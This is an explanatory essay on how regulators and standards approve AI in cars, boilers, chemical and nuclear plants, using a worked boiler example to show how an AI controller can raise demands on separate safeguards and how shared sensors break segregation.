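In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car. It submits sample vehicles for testing and a description of the type, and the approval covers every car that matches the description. The law also allows separate approval of systems and components, so a braking system or a lamp can have its own approval before anyone fits it to a car.

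Since 2022, EU rules have also provided for type-approval of the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. The implementing regulation defines this system as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving within stated operating conditions. Because this definition is based on function, it includes the cameras, radar and computers the car needs to drive itself, which makes the approved unit far larger than the AI model. According to the regulation's recitals, the manufacturer's information document for the driving system uses the relevant entries from the template for the whole vehicle.

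The EU scheme for these approvals covers at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type a year, according to a recital reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. That limit has not applied to automated valet parking since 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). It appears to remain for other driverless vehicles.

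Automated valet parking is awkward for a regime that approves vehicles, because equipment in the building can do much of the driving. The driver gets out at the entrance and the car parks itself, in some systems with help from the garage. In a service that Bosch and Mercedes-Benz developed at Stuttgart airport, for instance, sensors in the garage monitor the route and the garage's equipment guides the car. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* notes that the rules cover how vehicles interact with "smart" garage infrastructure. But cars of the same type will use different garages, and approving the car cannot by itself show that each garage keeps its sensors clean.

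#### The UN rules

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as UN Regulation 185, on the approval of motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Countries have six months to object to it, so it cannot have come into force by early December.

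The forum also prepared a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation, for countries that do not use UN type-approval. Both rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must do four things under the parallel text:

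1. run a safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and controlling risks within the company;
2. test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
3. document the safety case for the entire driving task;
4. monitor the vehicles after release and report on them.

This widens the examination from the vehicle to the company. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. That makes sense for a system that will meet situations not found on any test track. It also makes approval depend a good deal on the examiner's ability to judge an argument, and two authorities could reasonably judge the same argument differently.

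#### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a type of car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles and investigate defects afterwards. The standards traditionally cover matters such as brakes, lamps and crash protection, not how well software drives, so a car whose software drives badly can still meet all of them. States add their own conditions. For example, California requires permits for driverless vehicles.

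If a safety defect is found, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix it free of charge, even if the vehicle meets the standards. A recall can concern a much smaller unit than the certified vehicle. In November 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because of a fault in the subsystem that decided what the car should do after a collision.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries can apply the parallel UN text through either self-certification or national type-approval. Under self-certification, a US manufacturer might have to write a safety case, but no authority would necessarily read it before the cars were on the road.

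### Buildings as collections of approved products

Section A of Annex I to the EU AI Act lists laws for lifts, gas appliances and pressure equipment, but none for buildings. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes the Annex I list as exhaustive and says the Act does not widen the scope of product law. An AI system that manages an entire building can therefore enter the product route only through a particular product, such as a lift or a boiler.

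Each of the three laws has its own boundary:

- The unit in lift law is the lift as installed in its shaft, so somebody inspects it in the actual building. The lift installer and the person responsible for the building work must also keep each other informed.
- Gas law covers the appliance, and also "fittings", which include control devices made for building into an appliance. The AI controller in our example might be a fitting, and would then need its own assessment.
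- Pressure equipment law covers vessels and pipes, and also assemblies that a manufacturer puts together as a working whole. It does not cover an assembly that the user puts together on site under the user's own responsibility.

Suppose the owner of the boiler plant buys a second AI system, from another vendor, to save electricity on ventilation. One mild night, it slows the fan that supplies the boiler room with air. The boiler controller has set the damper for a thin margin of excess air, so the burner now gets less air than the setting implies, and the flame starts to produce carbon monoxide. The notified body approved the boiler on the assumption that the room would have enough air, as the installation instructions require. The fan's manufacturer checked that the fan would not injure anyone or catch fire. Both assessments were correct, but neither covered how the two products affect each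 other.

On a production line, someone would probably have examined the same connection, because machinery law treats machines that work as a whole as one machine. EU product law has no equivalent for buildings. National building authorities check ventilation and fire safety, but mainly during construction or major works, and installing a new controller in an existing cabinet may not require their permission. EU energy law requires automation in many large non-residential buildings, but its purpose is efficiency.

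The burner safeguard may still catch the carbon monoxide, and a good heating engineer may notice the problem on a visit, but neither amounts to an examination of the combined installation. Unless a contract or national rule makes someone else responsible for that examination, it falls to the owner, who bought two approved products and has little reason to suspect that nobody approved the combination.

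### Hazardous sites

Regulators of dangerous sites come closest to examining everything together. Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, the unit is the "establishment", the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. At the more hazardous sites, the operator must write a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and shows how the site prevents them and limits their effects. A public authority examines the report, and the operator reviews it at least every five years. Authorities must also identify neighbouring sites where an accident at one could set off an accident at another.

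On such a site, this procedure treats an AI system that controls a reactor vessel as one possible cause of an accident, along with a corroded pipe or a tired shift supervisor, and does not assess it separately. This suits the boiler room's problem, since an analysis that starts from carbon monoxide or an explosion has to include the fan. But the directive applies only above certain quantities, which for natural gas are 50 tonnes for the basic duties and 200 tonnes for the full safety report. A boiler house that draws gas from the mains holds far less. The directive is also concerned with major accidents, so a robot that crushes one worker may be outside it even on a site that it covers.

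Nuclear regulation is stricter and does not depend on a product list. In Britain, an operator holds a licence for a particular site and must justify the safety of its activities there in a safety case. The United States licenses individual reactors. In both countries, the operator must cover any AI in the plant's safety justification, whatever certificate the vendor supplies.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, offers principles and does not create a new approval for AI. It recommends that developers start from established nuclear safety engineering and take more care the worse the consequences of a failure and the greater the AI's autonomy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI strategy had already outlined levels of autonomy, from software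 that assists a human decision to a machine that decides without human intervention. On such a scale, the same model moves up a level when the plant stops requiring an operator to confirm its output, a change that a certificate for the model alone could not show.

A full nuclear-style safety case would be excessive for a building's boilers, but its order of work is useful. The operator first describes the installation and its possible accidents, and only then asks how the AI could contribute to them.

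| Regime | Unit | Examiner | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Section A products | The lift, gas appliance or other product, with its AI | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product law | Interactions with other products in the building |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | A machine, a line that works as a whole, or a safety component | The manufacturer, with a notified body for some categories | Most AI Act requirements until the delegated acts apply; the AI Act's deployer duties |
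| EU approval of automated driving | The driving system of a vehicle type | A national approval authority | The upkeep of each garage or road that the vehicle uses |
| UN Regulation 185, adopted but not yet in force | The vehicle type with regard to its driving system, and the manufacturer's safety management | A national approval authority | The upkeep of roads and other surroundings |
| US federal vehicle law | The vehicle at certification; the defect at recall | The manufacturer before sale, NHTSA afterwards | Official approval of the software's driving before sale |
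| EU law on major chemical hazards | The whole establishment | The operator, then a public authority | Sites below the thresholds; smaller accidents |
| Nuclear licensing in Britain and the US | The licensed site or reactor | The operator, then the nuclear regulator | A general approval of the AI for use elsewhere |
| A whole building under EU product law | None | None; national authorities check some aspects | Interactions between separately approved products |

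## Separating the AI from the functions that keep the plant safe

Nobody can check a large learned model line by line, as an engineer can check an ordinary control program. Plant engineers can get around this by leaving protection, as they did long before AI, to a separate, conventional device that detects the dangerous condition and brings the equipment to a safe state, whatever the controller is doing. If that device is independent of the AI, an examiner can concentrate on the device and examine the AI lightly.

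In the boiler plant, the device is the burner safeguard. Suppose it has its own detectors for flame and carbon monoxide, a simple circuit that decides whether to stop, and a spring-loaded gas valve that closes as soon as it loses current. This supports the vendor's argument that a failed model would only leave the building cold. But the argument holds only if nothing connects the AI to the safeguard, and it does not account for how often the AI makes the safeguard act.

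### Layers of protection

Process engineers think of a plant's defences as layers. In the boiler room, the controller's fixed limits come first, then an alarm that brings a technician, then the burner safeguard, and finally the carbon monoxide alarms in the rooms above. (People are a layer too, though a less predictable one.)

In a layers-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that frequency by each layer's probability of failing. Two layers that each fail one time in ten let through one event in a hundred, but only if their failures are unrelated. If both layers depend on the same power supply, the second adds no protection when that supply fails.

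Under IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, an analyst may not claim that an ordinary control system used as a protective layer cuts risk by more than a factor of ten. The analyst also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The analyst can therefore claim a modest risk reduction at best for the fixed limits in the AI cabinet, and even less if they run on the same computer as the model they are meant to restrain.

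Inherently safe design is preferable to protective devices. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 repeats the order of priority in IEC 61508: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. An example of inherently safe design is a mechanical linkage that opens the air damper whenever the gas valve opens, leaving the AI only a small range to adjust. The linkage needs no sensor and no decision. The technical report covers only guards and protective devices, so an owner who follows it alone could overlook the linkage.

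### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers a scheme for deciding how much examination an AI component needs. The scheme has two axes. One is the usage level, which depends on the AI's role relative to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a boiler plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A learned flame detector that shuts the gas valve |
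| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions | A model that checks the flame detector for wear |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that generates the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A fuel saver that changes how often the safeguard must act |
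| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | A program that writes the monthly energy report |

The other axis is the technology class. AI is in class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. It is in class II if those standards are only partly sufficient but additional methods can cover the rest, and in class III if no known methods are enough. One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic may be class I, while the trained network that runs on them is more likely class II or III.

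The class depends on what engineers can verify, not on whether anybody used machine learning. If the boiler vendor reduced its model to a short table of ratios for different loads, and a heating engineer verified every entry, the table could be class I.

Combining the axes gives the following result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing safety standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
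| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

Level D is also the only level where the scheme allows a model to keep learning in service. At the other levels, models must be trained offline, during development.

The line between C and D is therefore the most important one in the scheme. A network that nobody knows how to verify is acceptable in D but has no accepted route to approval in C. The technical report describes the scheme as an example and imposes no requirements, but a vendor still has a strong reason to argue that its system belongs in D.

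### How the AI changes the risk from outside the safety function

A safety function that acts rarely, such as a burner cut-off, is only needed when the equipment reaches a dangerous condition. Each such occasion is a demand. The frequency of hazardous events is then the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability that the safeguard fails when needed

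Suppose that under the old conventional controls, carbon monoxide would have reached the cut-off level once every ten years, which is 0.1 demands a year on the safeguard, and that the safeguard fails one time in a hundred. There would then be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 hazardous events a year, or one every thousand years.

Because the AI controller runs with a thinner margin, small disturbances such as a gust across the chimney push the flame into the dangerous range, and demands on the safeguard rise to 0.5 a year. The safeguard is unchanged and as reliable as before, but the frequency of dangerous events it fails to stop is now 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, five times what it was.

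Now suppose that, to save money, the installer used one analyser to measure both oxygen for the AI and carbon monoxide for the safeguard. A pump draws flue gas to the analyser through a thin tube. If the tube cracks, room air leaks in and dilutes the sample. The oxygen reading rises, so the AI reduces the air to the burner. The flame then produces more carbon monoxide, but the same leak lowers that reading too, so the safeguard does not trip.

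If such faults cause 5% of the demands, the safeguard fails on all of those and on one in a hundred of the rest:

(0.5 × 0.05 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.025 + 0.00475 ≈ 0.03

| Situation | Demands per year | Hazardous events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controls | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| AI controller, independent safeguard | 0.5 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| AI controller, with 5% of demands from a fault that also blinds the safeguard | 0.5 | about 0.03 | about 34 years |

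These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A small share of common faults soon outweighs everything else. In the last row, a safeguard ten times as reliable would lower the total only from 0.030 to about 0.025, because reliability doesn't help against a false reading. A separate carbon monoxide sensor would bring the total back to 0.005. Even if only one demand in 500 came from a cracked tube, that would add 0.001 a year, as much as the entire risk under the old controls.

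IEC 61508 uses this multiplication only for safety functions that act no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The multiplication also counts hazardous events rather than injuries, and a hazardous event such as carbon monoxide filling an empty boiler house may harm nobody.

An owner would struggle to measure the change at one plant. At 0.5 demands a year, a year without a trip is more likely than not, so the owner can learn almost nothing from such a year. The vendor can measure the change much more easily if it has, say, 200 similar plants, because it should see about 100 trips a year instead of the 20 expected under the old controls. An auditor should therefore ask the vendor for trip counts from every site, and ask the owner how often carbon monoxide has come close to the cut-off level without reaching it.

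#### Level C or level D

On these figures, the boiler controller belongs at level C even if the segregation is perfect. The technical report's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

On this reading, an AI that controls equipment could still reach level D, even though every controller affects the demand rate. The definition of level D also requires "behaviour control", so a vendor would have a reasonable claim to D if something outside the model kept the demand rate at or below the level that the safeguard's designers assumed. The vendor would have to show this with more evidence than a wiring diagram.

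The problem also arises with AI meant to make a plant safer. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks, one group of models estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings, and another model forecasts how the cloud will spread, with confidence bounds. Operators can then act before the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, about 4% in air. An independent emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, triggers at that concentration whatever the AI forecasts.

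Flehmig and colleagues put their AI at level D. Yet it is meant to let operators avoid emergency shutdowns, so the shutdown system would be needed less often, which is level C by the technical report's example. In their design, the AI and the shutdown system can also use the same sensors. The shutdown system would still override a bad forecast, but a sensor that read too low could both make the forecast wrongly reassuring and delay the shutdown.

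The system is a research design, tested on data from an open-ended channel and not on a ship. Its average error in predicted concentration was about 0.018. This appears to be a fraction of the air's volume. If so, the error is about 1.8%, nearly half of the 4% threshold, which is a good reason to keep the shutdown independent of the AI, as the design does.

An AI that reduces demands on the safeguard would lower the calculated risk. For instance, halving the boiler's original demand rate would halve the frequency of hazardous events. But an owner who then relied on this reduction, such as by testing the safeguard less often, would make the AI part of the plant's protection. The technical report allows for helpful AI at level C only where its failure "is not critical to the level of acceptable risk".

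### Keeping the model's outputs within limits

TR 5469 describes three architectures for containing a component that might misbehave, and a designer can combine them:

- A conventional backup takes over, or the equipment shuts down, when a monitor detects a problem.
- A supervisor restricts the component to outputs known to be safe.
- Several different AI components vote on the output, or the system merges their results.

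The boiler's controller program is a supervisor, but its fixed limits are hard to set. If they preserve the old margin of spare air, the demand rate doesn't change, but the boiler saves no fuel. The technical report notes more generally that simple limits can restrict a component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using machine learning. If the limits are loose enough to save fuel, they allow some of the added risk.

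Better limits depend on the state of the plant. The damper takes a few seconds to move, and the flue gas takes longer to reach the sensor, so a ratio of air to gas that is safe with a steady flame may be dangerous while the gas valve is opening. Control engineers can calculate a set of states from which the equipment can always return to safety, and design the controls to intervene before it leaves that set. This method, which uses barrier functions, guarantees safety only for disturbances up to an assumed worst case. It also tends to be cautious, which again uses more fuel.

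A monitor needs a way to determine when to hand over to the backup. Checking that each input is within its normal range is not enough, because a model's training data often lacks certain combinations of values. The data may include outdoor temperatures of −10°C and periods of low heat demand, but never both at once. Relying on the model's own confidence is no safer, since neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs. The monitor also has to trigger the handover early, because detecting a bad ratio only after carbon monoxide has built up is of little use.

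However, limits on the output cannot correct a false input. With the cracked tube, the controller program may receive a ratio well within its limits even though the flame needs more air.

#### The successor to TR 5469

A more demanding document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the requirements from the German standards body DIN, the scope includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, AI inside safety functions, and AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are to use the document alongside existing functional safety standards, not instead of them.

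In June 2026, ISO listed all three parts of ISO/IEC TS 22440 as committee drafts. Voting and comments on the examples had closed on 11 April, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Reynolds & Moore, a consultancy whose engineer votes in the drafting group, warned at the end of June that the content might still change, in a webinar notice titled *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026). Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so a vendor that advertises compliance with TS 22440 today can only mean compliance with a draft.

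### What breaks segregation

To find out whether the boiler plant's AI controller and safeguard are separate in practice, an auditor has to look for everything the two have in common, because a block diagram would show them in separate boxes either way.

| Connection | What can go wrong | How an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One fault misleads both the AI and the safeguard | Trace each signal by hand from the flue to the gas valve; feed test gas in at the sampling point and compare the readings |
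| Gas valve | The AI's motor and the safeguard act on one valve, which jams open | Look for a second shut-off valve; trip the safeguard while the AI is calling for full flow |
| Computer | A crash or overload on the AI's computer delays the safeguard | Find out which hardware runs each function; halt the AI's computer and time a shutdown |
| Network | Someone with access to the AI can change the safeguard's settings | List every account and connection that can write to the safeguard, and try each from the AI's side |
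| Power | A voltage dip upsets both | Cut each supply in turn, then lower it gradually, and watch the gas valve |
| Bypass | The safeguard is off while the burner runs | Compare the bypass log with the burner's running hours |
| Maintenance | A technician calibrates both sensors with the same wrong test gas | Compare dates, names and gas bottle numbers on the calibration records |

An AI program can sometimes share a computer with the safeguard and still qualify for level D. The technical report gives a "sandbox" or "hypervisor", software that keeps programs on one machine apart, as an example of adequate separation. Such software can stop a faulty AI program from overwriting the safeguard's memory, but it doesn't protect the safeguard from a failed processor or an overheated cabinet. Sharing is therefore hard to justify for a boiler, where a separate safeguard is cheap and widely available.

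If the AI and the safeguard share a power supply, a complete power cut is still safe because a spring closes the gas valve when the current fails. A partial loss is worse because the voltage might fall far enough to make the safeguard's electronics malfunction but not far enough to let the spring close the valve. An auditor who tests only a complete power cut will miss this problem.

Bypassing the safeguard can undo the other precautions. If site staff leave it bypassed for 1% of the year while the burner runs, about 88 hours, its probability of failure on demand rises from 0.01 to about 0.02. With the AI controller's 0.5 demands a year, the frequency of hazardous events doubles from 0.005 to about 0.01 a year. This assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which is optimistic if staff use bypasses to work on a burner that is already giving trouble. The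 AI may also lead staff to use more bypasses. If the thinner margin makes the safeguard trip more often, staff who are tired of restarting the boiler at night have a motive to leave the safeguard bypassed.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

The network connection has changed most, because a learning controller usually comes with a link to its vendor. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, and the definition expressly includes building management systems. The guidance is voluntary and written for owners and operators of critical infrastructure,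 but most of it would suit a private boiler house.

The official document lists the bypassing of safety processes among the main risks of adding AI to a plant. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". According to the document, these models are likely to be used mainly in business networks, while smaller predictive models work close to the machinery.

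The agencies prefer network designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant. This works well for the guidance's fictional worked example, a program that predicts when maintenance is needed. It is harder for the boiler controller, which has to send a ratio back every few seconds and receive new versions from the vendor. The nearest equivalent is an interface that accepts only one number from the AI, the ratio, with updates passing through a separate, guarded connection that the owner opens when needed. Neither the interface nor the update connection should reach the safeguard.

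CISA also wants AI-controlled processes to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control at thresholds set in advance. It notes that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for a plant to fail, and asks operators to include them in their safety and incident procedures. In the boiler room, the AI's computer might freeze while the last ratio it set stays in force. The control panel would still show a steady flame, as in normal operation. A common remedy is a counter that the AI's computer has to keep advancing. If the counter stops, the controller program switches to a fixed ratio with plenty of air.

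Some of the advice conflicts with the purpose of such controllers. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice. But a technician cannot approve a new gas-air ratio every few seconds, so if this advice were followed literally, the boiler controller could only recommend settings. The agencies also accept human intervention triggered by safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors, which is more realistic here.

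### AI already in control of cooling and chemical plants

In the best-known case of AI control in buildings, the AI company DeepMind announced in 2016 that its models had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. At that stage, the models recommended settings and people decided whether to apply them.

By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly. DeepMind described how it worked in a blog post that year, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to models in the cloud, which chose the actions predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The system checked each action against constraints the operators had defined, and the data centre's local control system then checked it against its own constraints. If the AI stopped controlling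 the cooling, conventional rules took over, and operators could switch the AI off at any time. Energy savings averaged about 30%.

DeepMind also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and acknowledged that this reduced the savings, which is the same trade-off as with the boiler's limits. Cooling is an easier case, though, because operators usually have time to react when a data centre gets too warm, and the main loss is equipment and service, whereas carbon monoxide from a boiler can kill people in their sleep.

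Later projects applied similar methods in other buildings and in industry. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial sites. In the same year, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days. Staff had previously adjusted the valves by hand. The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its AI agents were controlling gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia.

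These cases show that learned controllers can run real equipment for long periods behind conventional constraints, but they are weaker evidence about safety. The main results the companies report are savings in energy and steam, and DeepMind's post gives no count of how often protective devices acted before and after the AI took over. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell whether a plant has moved from the first row of the boiler calculation to the second.

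### Functions with no simple safe state

This approach assumes that a safe state exists and that a simple device can detect when the system should enter it. Driving is the standard counterexample. A car travelling at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway is not safe with its engine off, and stopping suddenly could kill people in the vehicles behind. A simple device also cannot detect that the AI has overlooked a pedestrian, because detecting pedestrians is difficult. A safeguard that could do so reliably would need perception about as good as the AI's, and would probably be another AI.

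The technical report says that technical supervision is sometimes not feasible, for example where decisions are highly complex. Flehmig and colleagues note that a conventional controller may not reliably handle unstructured data such as images.

One reply is to monitor the perception system. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a verifiable monitor that detects when an AI component has failed without any sign, and then triggers a safe state. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the monitor would count as a safety mechanism, and most of the safety argument would rest on it rather than on the AI. It could catch some failures, for instance by checking that a pedestrian does not vanish from one camera frame to the next. It is harder to see how it would notice a pedestrian the AI never detected, unless it had its own sensor. The monitor also has to be quick, because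 a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in a second.

Designers can also use several AI components that are unlikely to make the same mistake. In their 2022 slides on the draft of TR 5469, Egawa and Mariani presented this as the option for designers who have neither a conventional backup nor known limits. The published version lists ways to make the components differ, such as using separate teams, training data, hardware and sensors. If two systems each miss one pedestrian in a thousand and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as low sun or an unusual costume, both will fail about once in ten thousand. Adding radar to a camera is therefore likely to help much more than training a second network on the same pictures.

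Vehicle engineers also argue that a safe state can be a manoeuvre, such as slowing down, moving to the hard shoulder and stopping there, instead of a stop on the spot. This is an improvement, but the car needs working perception to carry it out. In the collision behind Cruise's 2023 recall, the robotaxi stopped after the impact, then tried to pull over to reduce the risk and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath, causing further injury.

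The most convincing reply is to restrict the operating conditions. In a car park at walking pace, stopping is nearly always safe, and a simple distance sensor can trigger it. The same driving model could then have an independent safeguard in the car park but not on the motorway, so how lightly an examiner can treat the model depends on where it drives.

On the motorway, the AI is part of the safety function, so it is at level A1 and faces the full difficulty of class II or III. The same is true of learned person detection on a factory floor if nothing else stops the machine. Keeping AI out of such functions may also reduce safety, because AI may detect dangers that no conventional device can. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post by the head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that an engineer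 who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why. He suggests that engineers may at some point have to explain why they did not use AI, if it would have prevented the accident. He adds that some people think this point has already passed for applications simpler than driving.

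## What tests of the model alone show about the installed system

On the motorway, no simple device can protect people from the AI's mistakes, so an examiner needs evidence about the AI itself. The easiest evidence to get comes from testing the model away from the machine it will control. An evaluator feeds the model recorded inputs, such as camera frames or a winter of boiler readings, and scores its outputs against the correct answers. Suppliers and buyers would like to use that score to judge how the car or the boiler room will perform, and sometimes they can do so.

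### Why suppliers test the component alone

Two laboratories that run the same model on the same recordings should get the same score, and either can repeat the test overnight. Live tests take longer and their scores vary more. Even in a simulator, one driving model's score can differ by about five points out of 100 between runs (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). Recordings also let an evaluator test thousands of situations that nobody would stage on a road.

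A company that sells one pedestrian detector to ten car makers can test it thoroughly once, and all ten can use the result. The detector is also the only part the company controls. The car makers choose the camera mounting, the brakes and the top speed, and some of the cars may not exist yet.

The best argument for testing the model alone comes from retraining. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out a safety argument that connects crashes to a detector's errors in single frames. When engineers retrain the detector, they have to measure those errors again, but the rest of the argument stays the same. Once a car maker has established that connection, it can therefore learn a lot about the vehicle from a cheap test of each new version of the detector.

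### Assumptions that connect a component to a vehicle

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 distinguishes between items and elements. An item is a system, or a combination of systems, that performs a vehicle function such as emergency braking. An element is any part of an item, from a subsystem to a single software unit.

A detector's supplier often doesn't know which item the detector will end up in, so the standard allows the supplier to develop it as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions of use and shows that the detector meets its safety requirements if those assumptions hold. The car maker then checks each assumption against the actual car, and has to change the car or the detector if an assumption doesn't hold.

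If the supplier assumes a clean camera, a top speed of 50 km/h and braking software that tolerates four missed frames in a row, its test results apply only to cars that meet those conditions. Limiting the results this way works well when the assumptions are written down. If the boiler vendor lists an accurate oxygen reading and enough air in the room, for example, an installer can check both on the first day. But unless the vendor also wrote that no other system may control the ventilation, nobody would have a reason to check this when the owner bought the second AI.

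ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in mass-produced vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a detector for stop signs:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers divide by the number of signs the car should meet in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
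3. From the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the decision software needs, they derive a requirement for the detector. It must detect a sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
4. They combine this with requirements on false detections and on position into one measure they can test, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, which must hold across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

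Much can go wrong in the last two steps. A detector that misses every twentieth frame meets the 95% requirement. If all the signs are in view for about as long, so does a detector that misses one sign in twenty the whole time it is in view. A car that relied on the second detector would drive past the signs it missed. The combined measure also lets a gain in one respect offset a loss in another, so Hawkins requires engineers to justify the 0.90 threshold against all three original requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 then requires tests of the integrated AI system and validation in the vehicle, but the worked example ends with the component.

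A related method, AMLAS, helps engineers build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a demonstration emergency-braking system and reports 34 pieces of safety evidence. Under the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the system's safety requirements are an input. A team can therefore use AMLAS to show that a detector meets its requirements, but needs other work to show that they were the right ones. The same research programme later published a separate method for the whole system in its environment, which "sits above" AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

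### Five missed frames in a row

Suppose a detector misses a person in 2% of frames, and five misses in a row cause a collision. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five frames is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses a person in either all five frames or none, the chance is 2%, about six million times as high. The detector's score is the same in both cases.

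Most real detectors will be somewhere in between. If *r* is the chance that a miss follows a miss, the chance of five misses is 0.02 × *r*⁴:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all five frames |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 3.2 in a billion |
| 20% | about 1 in 31,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 800 |
| 90% | about 1 in 76 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 50 |

The lower rows are more realistic for many important cases. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. For example, a detector that misses someone in a dark coat at dusk will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later.

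Recorded drives contain long gaps of this kind. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds and another vehicle ahead for 38 frames. Some of these misses may be less serious than they sound, because the study also counts a detection as a miss if it is more than two metres out of place. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the study's criticality thresholds, so a raw error count can exaggerate the danger as well as hide it.

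Detectors also miss more objects in some scenes than in others. The drone detector in *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) found 87.5% of objects overall, but the rate ranged from 52% to 99% across sequences. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided more collisions as its detection rate rose, but only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect on collisions.

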